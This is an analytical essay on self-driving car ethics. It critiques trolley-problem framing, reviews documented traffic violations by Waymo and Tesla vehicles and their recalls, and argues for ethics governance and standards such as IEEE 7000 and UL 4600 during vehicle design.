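*Doubting Driverless Dilemmas* (2020), by the psychologist Julian De Freitas, Andrea Censi, who co-invented rulebooks, and others, raised a stronger objection, which is that a car could rarely be sure it was in a dilemma. Suppose that a real dilemma arises once in a trillion planning cycles, or about 800 million miles at 30 mph, and that the software wrongly detects one only once in a billion cycles. There would be a thousand false alarms for every real dilemma. If the car responded by driving into a wall, it would kill passengers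 in situations where braking would have saved everyone. This is a convincing argument against any special procedure for sacrificing people, including one that passengers control with a knob.

In *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (2020), the philosopher Geoff Keeling argued that trolley cases don't have to be realistic. Scientists use artificial conditions to isolate one cause, and philosophers can use artificial cases to isolate one moral consideration. If a car must hit either one person or five, and everything else is equal, the case shows whether the number of people hit matters. If it does, engineers can take it into account in the more complicated situations that occur on real roads.

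This is a better defence of thought experiments than of surveys about them. A principle that is sound when death is certain may not apply to small risks. It seems wrong to kill a bystander to save two passengers, but every car journey puts bystanders at some risk for a much smaller benefit. In the experiments in *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles*, participants were more willing to save pedestrians when the pedestrians faced a greater risk. A survey in which somebody always dies therefore leaves out a factor that affects people's answers.

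In *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2016), Goodall gave a different reason for studying how cars divide harm, which is that they already do so in ordinary driving. In the example of the cyclist, no single pass presents a dilemma, and almost all end safely. But a fleet that makes ten million passes a year would seriously injure six cyclists if it drove close to them, or three cyclists and four passengers if it moved out. An engineer who sets the clearance at one metre instead of one and a half has chosen between those outcomes, perhaps without realising it. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan later called this the "statistical trolley dilemma".

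This version avoids most of the objections to the original. The manoeuvres are common, the car needs only probabilities, and engineers can make the decision long before any emergency. Himmelreich also wants ethicists to study everyday situations, such as approaching a crossing with a limited view, so the two sides largely agree on this point. Keeling wants to isolate the question of how much a passenger's safety should count relative to a cyclist's, and a weight in the cost function expresses the answer.

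Phil Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon, considers the trolley problem a distraction from more urgent decisions, above all whether a company should put a car on public roads before it has good evidence that the car is safe. He is right about the priority, because a car that fails to detect a pedestrian harms her no matter how its makers weighed her life against the passenger's, and such failures are much more common than dilemmas. But regulators can examine both a car's safety and how it divides risk between its passengers and other people. They could ask a company how much clearance its cars give cyclists at each speed, and how many of the people injured in its crashes were outside the car.

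## Which traffic rules have self-driving cars broken, and why?

Self-driving cars and driver-assistance systems have rolled through stop signs, run red lights, passed stopped school buses and driven into closed freeway lanes. Most recorded violations ended without a crash, and none is known to have involved a choice between victims.

The cause of a violation determines how to fix it. If a company programmed the car to break a rule, it can remove the feature. If the software missed a sign or misunderstood a scene, engineers have to improve its perception, which takes longer and is harder to verify. The software may perceive everything correctly and still do the wrong thing because nobody foresaw how its programmed rules would work in that situation. Engineers then have to change those rules or their order of priority.

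| Case | Cause |
|---|---|
| Teslas rolling through stop signs, 2020–2022 | Tesla chose this behaviour |
| Waymos driving past ramp-closure signs, April 2026 | Software did not recognise the signs |
| Waymos moving off beside stopped school buses, autumn 2025 | Unforeseen conflict between two rules |
| Waymos entering coned-off freeway lanes, May 2026 | Wrong priorities, failure to recognise the closure, or both |
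| A Waymo passing a school bus in Austin, January 2026 | Wrong answer from a remote worker, on preliminary evidence |
| Other school-bus incidents after Waymo's fix | Unknown |
| A Waymo trying to pass highway patrol cars, November 2026 | Unknown |
| Teslas running red lights and entering oncoming lanes | Unknown, under investigation |
| Tesla robotaxis speeding in school zones | Unknown, and so far only alleged |

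### A violation by design

In October 2020, Tesla gave some drivers a feature called "rolling stop", which let the car go through an all-way stop without stopping. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), it worked only if every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less, the car was travelling below 5.6 mph with a sufficient view, and its software detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. The driver also had to enable the feature in the profile settings, which meant choosing the "Assertive" driving mode, according to Motor Authority. If any condition failed, the car came to a full stop.

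The software did what Tesla intended. Tesla had in effect added its own exception to the stop-sign rule, much as a legislature might add one for slow cyclists to the solid-line rule, but no legislature had approved Tesla's exception.

After two meetings with NHTSA in January 2022, Tesla agreed to disable the feature. The recall covered 53,822 cars, though only drivers who had enabled the feature could have used it. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries linked to the feature in the 15 months since its release. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said there were "no safety issues" because the car slowed to about 2 mph and continued only if the view was clear. NHTSA held that the law also covers "intentional design choices that are unsafe", as TheBlaze reported, citing Reuters.

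Musk's argument depends on the car detecting everyone. If its sensors initially miss a cyclist, a full stop gives them a second or two longer to detect her than a rolling stop does. The lack of known crashes is somewhat reassuring, but the recall report doesn't give the number of junctions that cars rolled through, so nobody can calculate the risk from it.

Illegal parking is one of Waymo's most common violations, and it is harder to tell whether the company chose it. Its cars received 589 parking tickets in San Francisco in 2024, 4,178 in 2025 and 4,131 in 2026 by mid-July, according to *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* (Maxwell, 2026). The fines since the start of 2025 came to $957,008, or about $115 per ticket. One stretch of road near Pier 39 accounted for 577 tickets. With that many tickets in one place, Waymo must know that its cars stop there illegally, so letting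 them continue begins to look like a choice. Waymo says it is working to improve how its cars park.

### Stopping for a school bus, then driving on

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, and wait until the lights are off and the arm is retracted. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the bus had retracted its arm. By mid-November, Waymo knew of 12 police citations for the same behaviour.

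According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company had designed its cars to avoid getting in the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes moved off because its software calculated that it was blocking the bus.

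A rulebook can illustrate how this happens, although Waymo's planner is a learned system and may not rank its rules this way. Suppose that "do not obstruct a priority vehicle" ranks above "stay stopped for a school bus". While the software predicts that the bus will stay where it is, waiting obstructs nobody. Waiting and driving on both satisfy the higher rule, so the lower rule decides and the car stays stopped. If a new prediction method expects the bus to pull out, waiting would obstruct it and violate the higher rule, so the car drives on. The ranking was wrong from the start, but tests with the old prediction method might never have revealed it. Similarly, Waymo's cars already avoided blocking priority vehicles before the September release, but this had not caused them to pass school buses.

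Waymo corrected the software so that clearing the way no longer took priority over staying stopped. The update reached all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025, and Waymo filed a recall in December. It reported no collisions.

Waymo's cars continued to pass stopped school buses after the company wrote to the Austin school district in Texas on 5 November to reassure it about software updates. The district reported 19 violations, five of them after that letter, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Some of those five might have involved cars that didn't have the update yet. But when NHTSA opened an inquiry into the recall in November 2026, it said that most of the incidents it had identified had happened after 17 November 2025, when every car had the new software. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Reuters'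 *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). NHTSA is examining whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The conflict between Waymo's two rules evidently wasn't the only problem.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reconstructs one of the later incidents. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children. It then sent a remote assistance worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker replied "No", although the bus was flashing its red lights and had both stop arms out. The car then drove past the bus. Five human drivers also passed it, four of them before the Waymo did.

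These findings are preliminary, and the NTSB has not determined a probable cause. But the car initially did the right thing, and a human's answer led it to break the law. Any system that relies on remote approval, including Germany's, faces the same risk, because the person giving approval may be inattentive or lack information. Waymo could require more evidence than a single "No" before an unsure car moves, since waiting another half-minute behind a school bus does little harm.

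### Closed lanes and a police roadblock

Waymo's cars have also repeatedly driven into closed freeway lanes. In six incidents in Phoenix in April 2026, they drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones because they failed to detect the signs or interpret them correctly.

On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to the software giving too much priority to avoiding other dangers on the freeway "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". The cars may not have recognised the cones as a closure, in which case they need better perception. Or they may have recognised the closure but entered it to get away from merging traffic, which would mean the software lets other risks outweigh a lane closure. Elliot Slade, a passenger, said his car "started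 freaking out" as it approached a merge (The Washington Times, 2026), which could fit either explanation.

Waymo stopped its freeway service and recalled 3,871 cars. Its update addressed both explanations by improving recognition of construction zones and giving them higher priority. It also made cars slow down when they might be in one. This last measure is the most robust because it works even when the software hasn't clearly identified a construction zone. Freeway trips resumed on 25 June.

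This did not solve the problem either. Wilkins's *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (2026), citing the recall papers, reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo updated the software again on 6 November, but on 9 November three cars drove into lanes that workers had closed with cones. The Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that three cars entered a closure on Route 101 on 5 November, so the sources may be giving different dates for the same event.

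On 10 November, a video showed a Waymo on Interstate 280 in San Francisco speeding past traffic and coming dangerously close to a California Highway Patrol car. The patrol was running a traffic break, in which officers drive slowly across the lanes to hold back the vehicles behind them. The Waymo signalled, appeared to try to get past, and briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked its way (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

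Nobody has published the cause. The car may have failed to recognise the police vehicles, or recognised them but not the manoeuvre. A traffic break is difficult to infer from road markings and positions alone, because the lane ahead of the patrol car is physically clear and only the officer's authority closes it. Software that represented the patrol car only as a slow vehicle would try to overtake it. Jian and colleagues suspected a similar weakness in the research systems they tested in China. This explanation seems plausible, but confirming it would require the car's records.

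California's Department of Motor Vehicles changed Waymo's permit the next day to ban driverless operation on the state's freeways. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reported that the department cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" from the repeated entries into construction zones. The department acted on this pattern of violations without waiting for a serious crash. Waymo then paused freeway trips in its other markets too.

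On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. The first concerns closed lanes, and for now Waymo's only remedy is to keep its cars off freeways. The second concerns cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand, a fault Waymo had fixed before filing. A hand signal, like a traffic break, can override what the lights and lane markings permit, so software that has learned to go on a green light needs a separate way to recognise when a person is signalling it to stop.

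### Tesla's red lights and wrong lanes

When a driver-assistance system breaks a traffic rule, investigators also have to ask why the human driver didn't prevent it. NHTSA has been examining this question since 7 October 2025, when it opened investigation PE25012 into Tesla's Full Self-Driving. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) estimates that the investigation covers 2,882,566 vehicles. When the investigation opened, the agency had 58 reports, including 14 crashes with 23 injuries and no deaths.

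Many of the reports concerned red lights. In six, a Tesla entered a junction on red and collided with another vehicle, and four of those crashes caused injuries. Some cars apparently stopped for the light, then drove off while it was still red. Several incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken action. The repetition suggests a cause specific to that junction, such as confusing signals or a map error, but NHTSA has not said what it was. In other reports, cars turned into oncoming lanes, crossed double yellow lines, or went straight from turn-only lanes.

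By 3 December, owners' complaints had risen from 44 to 62. NHTSA also had four media reports and 14 crash reports that companies must file, up from 11. Publicity may explain some of the increase, since drivers are more likely to complain once they know about an investigation.

In a letter to Tesla that day, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), the agency asked detailed questions about warnings:

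- What alerts does the system give when it is about to do something that may break traffic law?
- How soon after detecting the situation does it give them, in what form, and for how long?
- In each incident, how much time passed between the first alert and the violation?
- Could an attentive driver have intervened, even without an adequate warning?

For each crash, NHTSA also wanted a timeline, starting 30 seconds before the first violation, of what the system detected, whether this conflicted with the map, and what the driver was doing. Such a timeline could show whether a car that ran a red light failed to detect it or detected it but did not obey it.

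Drivers have much more time to intervene in some of these violations than in others. A surprised driver may need 1.5 seconds to react. In that time, a stopped car that sets off on red at 2 m/s² travels just over two metres, so an attentive driver could often stop it before it reached the cross traffic. A car that swerves into an oncoming lane at 30 mph covers 20 metres in the same time. Telling the driver to supervise is therefore a much weaker safeguard against swerving, unless the car announces the manoeuvre early.

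Tesla asked NHTSA for more time to respond, and in January 2026 it still had 8,313 records to check by hand for possible traffic violations, at about 300 a day, according to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026). On 4 March, NHTSA gave Tesla until 13 April to answer the questions about its tests and software changes. That extension is the latest known step in the investigation, and NHTSA has not announced a cause or a recall as a result of it. In March, a separate investigation into how Full Self-Driving handles poor visibility moved to the stage that usually precedes a recall, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026).

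The cause of a fatal crash in Buena Vista, New Jersey, is also unknown. Lambert (2026) reported in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* that a Tesla Model 3 ran a stop sign and killed an 82-year-old man, and that Tesla's own data confirm driver assistance was on. That does not establish whether the system missed the sign, detected it and drove on, or responded to something the driver did.

There is even less evidence about Tesla's robotaxis, which are supposed to drive themselves. On 9 October 2026, NHTSA began reviewing a petition, covering about 1,000 vehicles, that alleges they exceed the speed limit in active school zones. The petitioner supported the claim with three links to videos, and the agency's file lists no crashes, according to NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026). NHTSA has not yet decided whether to grant the request for a full investigation,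 and Tesla did not immediately answer a request for comment, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026).

If the allegation is true, the cars may be missing school-zone signs or misjudging when the lower limit applies, or Tesla may have chosen to have them keep up with traffic. To tell these explanations apart, NHTSA would need to know what speed limit the software was using at the time, which a video from outside the car cannot show.

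### Did a passenger's instruction cause any of these violations?

No recall report, investigation or news account of these cases attributes the violation to a passenger's instruction. The Waymo that passed the Austin bus in January was empty, and robotaxi passengers have no control for asking the car to go faster. Such a case could have gone unrecorded, especially with a driver-assistance system.

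The cases closest to a passenger instructing a car to break the law involve settings chosen by drivers. A Tesla rolled through stop signs only if its driver had enabled the feature that allowed it. Tesla's February 2023 recall partly concerned drivers who set the car to exceed the speed limit. NHTSA found that problem in its own tests, and Tesla knew of 18 warranty claims that might be related but no injuries or deaths, according to Michigan Public (2023). In both cases, the person who chose the setting was legally the driver.

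One incident resembles Tegmark's story about the airport. Wilkins writes that in May 2026, a Waymo carrying a couple in San Francisco unexpectedly drove onto a freeway and sped through a construction zone with police in pursuit. Wilkins mentions no request to hurry.

These cases fit Kuipers's concern about the smaller decisions that programmers overlook better than Tegmark's concern about literal obedience. Waymo's cars passed school buses to avoid blocking them, and may have entered closed lanes to avoid other hazards. Both aims are reasonable, but they led to violations when the software gave them too much weight. Keeping a passenger's hurry out of the planner doesn't prevent this.

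### Low injury rates and repeated violations

Waymo's overall safety record is much better than these incidents might suggest. Waymo analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, as Sataua reported. Waymo puts the reduction at 95% for serious crashes, according to Rivers. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said while announcing the first school-bus recall that its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers (Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses*).

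The cars could have this injury record and still break traffic laws repeatedly, because most violations don't injure anyone. If comparable human drivers had four injury crashes per million miles, they would have 1,080 over 270 million miles, and an 82% reduction would leave 194. A car that illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone adds nothing to that total. Even if one in a thousand illegal passes injured a child, a hundred passes would add an average of only 0.1 injury crashes, far too few to notice among 194.

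Automated vehicles don't drink, get tired or look at their phones, so they avoid many of the crashes that people cause, but their known violations often involve unusual situations that a person would understand immediately, such as an officer holding back traffic. An average over all miles mostly reflects ordinary driving, so it can remain excellent even if the cars handle a rare situation badly. A car can also injure someone while driving below the posted limit, as a Waymo did to a child in Santa Monica.

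A lack of collisions is also weak evidence that a particular violation is safe. If each of the 19 passings reported in Austin had carried a 15% chance of a collision, the chance of seeing none would still have been about one in twenty. The true risk was surely much lower, but 19 passings without a collision cannot establish that. Children getting off a bus and road workers behind a row of cones rely on every driver obeying the rules, so a car that breaks one removes a protection even when nobody is in its path. Waymo plans to expand from about 4,000 cars to 20,000 in 14 months, according to Maxwell. If each car kept breaking rules at the same rate, the number of violations would increase fivefold.

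Waymo calculated the 82% figure itself, and it depends on how well the company's human comparison group matches the roads its cars use. Tesla's figures are harder to rely on. In June 2026, Senator Markey's office (2026) published a letter, based on a Reuters investigation, arguing that the analysis behind Tesla's safety claims for Full Self-Driving was weak and misleading. NHTSA has asked Tesla how many miles its cars drive with the system on. Turning the 62 complaints into a rate requires that number, and the rate would probably still be too low because many drivers never file a complaint.

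Regulators could learn more by counting violations as a share of the opportunities to commit them. For school buses, they could divide the number of stopped buses that Waymo's cars passed illegally by the number the cars encountered, then compare that rate with the rate for human drivers at the same stops. Bus cameras in Austin already record both Waymo's cars and human drivers. Waymo's safety board reviewed how often human drivers pass school buses before it decided on the December 2025 recall, but the recall report gives neither that rate nor Waymo's.

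## How are these cases used to argue for ethics governance during design?

Waymo changed how its cars treat school buses only after they had driven past several of them. Many engineers, lawyers and philosophers think companies should deal with such conflicts earlier, while they are still designing the car. They want ethics governance, which means set procedures for deciding how a car should treat people, with someone answerable for each decision. The usual argument for it has four steps:

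1. The car will meet conflicts between instructions, rules and safety when no person has time to deliberate.
2. Choices that people made during design determine how the car responds.
3. Every car with the same software will respond in the same way.
4. An accountable person should therefore make those choices in advance and record the reasons.

### Testing the argument

In an emergency there is no time to deliberate, but a late passenger usually states her wishes before the car pulls away, and a car that has stopped for a school bus can wait. A person could decide such cases on the spot, as Germany's technical supervisors do. People could not decide everything this way, because a twenty-minute trip to the airport involves 12,000 trajectories, too many for anyone to review individually. Designers also have to decide when the car should ask a person, so even on-the-spot decisions depend on an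 earlier design choice.

The claim that design choices determine the response is harder to defend when the car has learned to drive from examples. In the roundtable *Ethics, Safety, and Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman, Kuipers and colleagues, 2021), Phil Koopman pointed out that any values in a purely learned system are implicit in its training data. His team had tested a widely used computer vision system and found that, with a little visual noise, it failed to detect people in yellow raincoats and high-visibility vests for long stretches of video. Nobody had chosen this failure, and it could not have been ruled on in a design meeting because it was unknown.

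Developers of learned systems still make choices, such as which recordings to train on, which mistakes to penalise and how many failures to accept before release. Although Waymo did not decide that its cars should pass school buses, it did decide that they should avoid blocking priority vehicles, and it released new prediction software without discovering how the two would interact. The argument therefore holds in a weaker form. Somebody can be accountable for what designers choose to test for and tolerate, even though designers do not choose every response. Governance also has to continue after design, because some behaviour appears only in testing or on the road.

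The cars in a fleet share the same faults, but one update can repair them all. Waymo sent its school-bus update to every affected car in less than two weeks. Companies can therefore leave minor matters, such as how gently to pull away from a junction, until they have some experience. They cannot wait when a fault could cause serious injury, because the update would arrive after somebody had been hurt.

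The conclusion also depends on an assumption missing from the four steps, that a recorded decision by an accountable person will be better or fairer than one engineers make in passing. This seems likely, because other people can challenge a decision only if they know about it. But companies may have legal reasons not to keep such records. In the 1970s, Ford sold the Pinto, a small car whose fuel tank could catch fire when another vehicle hit it from behind. A company memo that compared the cost of preventing fuel fires with a dollar value for each death became notorious after journalists published it. A lawyer who remembers that case may advise engineers not to write down how many injuries a saved minute is worth, so regulators will probably have to require these records.

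### Engineers, companies and regulators

*Self-Driving Cars* (Borenstein, Herkert and Miller, 2017) also starts with the Pinto. The philosopher Richard De George argued in 1981 that engineers should generally not have to challenge their managers' decisions, especially at the risk of their careers, and that regulators should bear the main responsibility for correcting dangerous designs. Borenstein and colleagues disagree. The Pinto met the rear-collision standards of its time but was still unsafe, and standards for self-driving cars have been slow to appear.

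Advocates of ethics governance also reject the excuse that no individual is responsible for a car because so many people work on it. Under rules that computing professionals and ethicists drew up, a person's responsibility does not shrink when more people join a project, and each person is answerable for the effects he or she could reasonably foresee. Any designer can foresee that passengers will ask a car to hurry. Designers also have a duty to look for failures that few would foresee, such as a vision system missing people in yellow raincoats.

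However, an engineer who objects to a dangerous feature may not be able to stop it, because a manager can give the work to someone else. William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami who took part in the roundtable, suspected that an ordinary engineer could achieve only so much by whistleblowing. Making engineers responsible for a release they cannot delay mainly gives the company someone to blame.

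Widen and Koopman therefore want more attention paid to who decides that a car is ready for public roads, and by what standard. Widen studied a 2021 stock-market filing by Aurora, a developer of self-driving lorries. He could not tell from the filing whether the company would wait to remove its safety drivers until it was confident that the software was safer than a human, or remove them sooner in the hope that the software would improve.

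Borenstein and colleagues propose that each company be required to show in monitored trials on test tracks that its cars would not make the roads less safe, much as drug companies must test a medicine before selling it. Such trials can reveal dangerous faults, but fatal crashes are too rare for them to establish a death rate. If human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a company's cars would need to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash for it to be 95% confident that they did no worse. Regulators therefore have to accept a mixture of evidence.

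*Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020), a report by an expert group appointed by the European Commission, concentrates on what companies and governments should do before anything goes wrong. It makes 20 recommendations. Under one of them, comfort and efficiency do not justify breaking a traffic rule, so a car should not break one because its passenger is late. Breaking a rule for safety may be acceptable if the car can explain its decision afterwards and the courts can judge it.

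Another recommendation is that no new car model or software update should cause more physical harm than conventional driving, either overall or to any one group, such as cyclists. A company could not then excuse a dangerous update by citing its fleet's good average safety record, as Waymo might have done when its cars passed school buses.

The group also wants policymakers to bring together engineers, companies, researchers and the public to agree on who is responsible for what. Otherwise, a sensor supplier and a carmaker may each assume that the other tests for yellow raincoats.

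In *AI4People*, Lütge, Poszler and colleagues (2021) give companies more detailed advice. Their committee, which included people from industry and universities, recommended that manufacturers keep records of their training data, log what their cars do, and have independent test centres audit them regularly. It also recommended that companies tell the public about collisions and the trade-offs in their algorithms. A carmaker that followed this advice would have to disclose, for example, how much weight its planner gives to journey time. The committee leaves it to policymakers to decide which rights take priority when they conflict.

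*Responsible Innovation in Self-Driving Vehicles* (2022), by the UK Government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, makes the most concrete proposal. Each company would publish a "safe and ethical operating concept", a list of constraints on the car's behaviour that states which take priority when they conflict. The company would have to show the regulator that the car follows this list. The regulator would also define "notifiable events", including traffic violations, that the company must report.

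In the centre's sample list, following directions from an authorised person ranks above keeping a safe distance but below avoiding collisions and staying on the road. This ranking could stop a car from obeying police who wave it onto the verge to get past a crash. Another constraint lets the car leave the road if that reduces the overall risk, but it is unclear whether this would cover every such case. Although the centre offered the list only as an illustration, it shows why publishing priorities is useful, since readers can find a gap before a car encounters it. Britain's draft safety principles of 2026 contain no such ranking, and the act behind them does not require companies to publish one.

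### What the standards ask for

IEEE 7000, a standard from the engineering association IEEE, describes how to take ethical values into account when designing any kind of system. Technology and Society, a site run by an IEEE society, lists its four main processes. Engineers describe how and where people will use the product, identify and rank the values at stake, turn those values into requirements, and design the product to reduce the risk of failing to meet them. A further process covers transparency. The standard also provides for traceability, according to IEEE (2021), so a reviewer should be able to follow a value such as pedestrian safety through to a particular design feature. ISO, the international standards body, adopted the standard in November 2022 as ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000 (ISO, 2022).

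ISO 39003, published in 2023, covers the ethics of safety in self-driving vehicles. It gives manufacturers guidance on what to consider when they design a car's decision-making and on checking that they have considered it. It does not prescribe what the car should decide.

UL 4600 is a standard for safety cases. Koopman was the main technical contributor to its first edition in 2020. New editions followed in 2022 and 2023, and the 2023 edition added material on lorries. The standard lists hazards and common mistakes that the safety case has to address, and requires an independent assessment. After release, the company has to monitor measurements that could show its assumptions are wrong. But UL 4600 sets no acceptable level of risk, and it explicitly excludes the ethics of how the car behaves and of the decision to release it.

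A company could therefore follow all three standards and still build a car that takes slightly more risk when its passenger is late. The company would have to identify the people affected, explain its priorities and provide evidence that the car was safe enough, but none of the standards forbids taking extra risk to save time. That prohibition would have to come from the law or the company's own requirements.

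### The fastest-route instruction in a design review

Suppose a robotaxi company wants to add an "I'm in a hurry" button. The product team proposes that the button should make the car choose a faster route, accelerate more briskly and pull out into smaller gaps at junctions. A review based on these standards and proposals might produce the following record:

| Stage | Entry |
|---|---|
| People affected | The passenger; pedestrians, cyclists and drivers along the way; people living on the streets the faster route uses |
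| Values in conflict | The passenger's time and freedom to choose; everyone else's safety |
| Requirement | The button changes only the route, and never adds a school at opening or closing time |
| Test | Run the same simulated scenes with and without the button; speed, gaps and clearances must not change |
| Sign-off | The head of safety, by name, with any objections attached |
| Monitoring | Compare violations and hard braking on trips with and without the button every week |

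Traffic law had already ruled out speeding, but smaller gaps are harder to rule out because pulling out into one can be legal. The reviewers could consult *Self-driving but guided by people* (Reed, Houghton and colleagues, 2023), which reports a UK survey about a self-driving bus. The survey was a first step towards the publicly chosen goal functions that Reed had proposed in 2021. It asked whether people would be happy for a delayed bus to take more risks, such as pulling out into a smaller gap, to catch up. The average of 1,502 responses was 3.39 on a scale from 0 (complete disagreement) to 10 (complete agreement). Most respondents came through Facebook and their views varied widely, so the average can't be taken as the view of the British public. But it gives the reviewers a reason to reject the smaller gaps, which would put other drivers at risk to save the passenger a few seconds.

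Accelerating faster would save very little time. Reaching 50 km/h at 2 m/s² instead of 1.5 m/s² saves about 1.2 seconds per stop, or 23 seconds on a trip with 20 stops. The reviewers could reasonably decide that this saving doesn't justify giving the planner an extra input.

The choice of route also affects other people. *Autonomous Vehicles and Embedded Artificial Intelligence* (2019) mentions routing cars away from schools as one choice that driving software could make. A planner that minimised travel time might instead send a car past a school just as the children were leaving.

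If the planner has no input for the button, engineers can confirm this by inspecting the software. But if the planner is a neural network that receives the passenger's words, they must rely on tests, which are much less conclusive. Even if 10,000 pairs of simulated scenes reveal no difference, the true failure rate could be as high as 3 in 10,000. If passengers press the button on 6,000 trips a day and each trip contains 50 such scenes, that rate would mean 90 failures a day. This is a strong reason to keep the request out of the planner.

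The person who signs off on the release must be able to refuse it, and their pay should not depend on how many passengers use the button. Under the UK Government proposal, the company would also need to revise its safety case for any change of priorities that might shift risk from one group of road users to another. Smaller gaps would probably count, but a button that changed only the route might not.

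After release, hard braking would give a much earlier warning than injuries. If cars normally brake hard on one trip in a hundred, the company should expect about 420 cases a week among the 42,000 hurried trips. A 20% increase would bring this to 504, a rise very unlikely to be due to chance. Injury crashes are too rare for a weekly check. At five miles a trip and 0.7 injury crashes per million miles, hurried trips would produce about eight a year, and a 20% increase would add fewer than two. The company would have to compare trips on similar roads at similar times, because people are more often in a hurry during rush hour. It should also decide in advance how large an increase would make it switch the button off.

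### What companies have adopted

In 2021 Koopman complained that many developers would not commit substantively to the industry's own safety standards, and that at least one was resisting them. Some companies have since become more open. Waymo published its approach to safety cases in 2023, and Aurora announced in 2025 that it had completed its safety case before it began running driverless lorries in Texas. The new UN regulation will make safety cases compulsory in the countries that apply it, which will probably matter more than voluntary commitments.

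Companies have published less about how they settle ethical questions. The driving principles that Chris Gerdes and his collaborators developed with Ford are among the most detailed to come from work with a carmaker. But they appeared in 2022, the same year Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI, their joint self-driving company. The closure left Ford without a driverless fleet to apply them to.

There is hardly any evidence that ethics governance makes cars safer. The reports from Europe and Britain give reasons for their recommendations, but no crash figures from companies that have followed them. IEEE 7000's drafters tested it in case studies, but according to Technology and Society, these examined the effects of using moral philosophy to identify values. A team might identify more values and still build a dangerous car. Companies are also difficult to compare because only a few have driverless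 fleets, and those fleets differ in their software and the cities they serve.

Waymo's school-bus recall shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge whether a safety board works. Waymo's board decided on the recall, but the company's cars kept passing stopped buses. The board may have been ineffective, or it may have prevented many other failures that nobody heard about. To find out, outsiders would need to compare Waymo with a similar company that has no such board.

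The Uber crash in Tempe is better evidence that a lack of governance is dangerous. Koopman considered poor safety culture and the absence of a real safety management system deeper causes of Elaine Herzberg's death than the technology. A design review would have required somebody to defend choices like Uber's one-second delay before braking. The reviewers might still have approved the delay, but they could have asked why the car didn't alert its operator at once.

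### Vague principles and weak committees

Many of the recommendations are so general that almost any company could claim to follow them. For example, the UK Government proposal requires an operating concept that "appropriately balances" progress and safety. Supporters of such principles reply that the details should come from public discussion and depend on the vehicle. This is reasonable, as long as the process ends with a requirement that a car could fail. Unlike the UK wording, the European group's rule that efficiency does not justify breaking a traffic law is such a requirement.

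Ethical commitments can also be good publicity. Widen noticed that Aurora promised in its filing to "do the right thing", but also described good judgement as always having "the best interest of the company and our partners in mind", which leaves out pedestrians. Lütge and colleagues would answer this criticism with independent audits. Those audits should include data on how the cars drive, because a company can hold every required meeting and still release a car that gives cyclists too little room.

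Another criticism is that ethics committees usually cannot stop anything. The British centre proposed a Committee on AV Ethics and Safety made up of experts and lay members. It would normally publish its advice but could not make policy or overrule the transport secretary. This limit has a good democratic justification, because voters can remove a government but not a committee. The regulator could also refuse to authorise a car after hearing the committee's advice. In the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, it matters more whether someone inside the company can block a release.

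Reviews also take time, and if driverless cars are already much safer than human drivers, more people will die in crashes while the cars are delayed. This is a serious objection to a long approval process for a whole fleet, but a weak one to reviewing an "I'm in a hurry" button, because delaying the button would only deprive passengers of a convenience.

### Are dilemmas a good way to make the case?

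Unavoidable-collision dilemmas have made many people aware that programming a car involves ethical choices. Questions about whom a car should kill attract far more attention than questions about how much room it should give a cyclist. Bonnefon and colleagues, writing for the European Commission, credit the debate about these dilemmas with showing that avoiding crashes is a societal problem as well as a technical one.

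But a review that started from a dilemma would examine the car's last half-second before a crash, although it is more useful to examine earlier decisions. Benjamin Kuipers remarked in the roundtable that learner drivers are taught to slow down when they turn into a narrow street where something might suddenly block the way. He called such moments "upstream decision points". For a crash in such a street, it would be more useful to ask how fast the car entered it.

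People also agree less about dilemmas than about everyday driving. When Reed and colleagues asked whether a bus facing an unavoidable collision should put its own passengers first, the average answer was 5.23 out of 10, and a quarter of respondents chose the exact midpoint. Respondents agreed more strongly, at 7.68 on average, that the bus should not cross double white lines to overtake a cyclist riding at 14 mph. Companies that waited for a consensus on dilemmas would delay decisions on which the public already has a fairly clear view.

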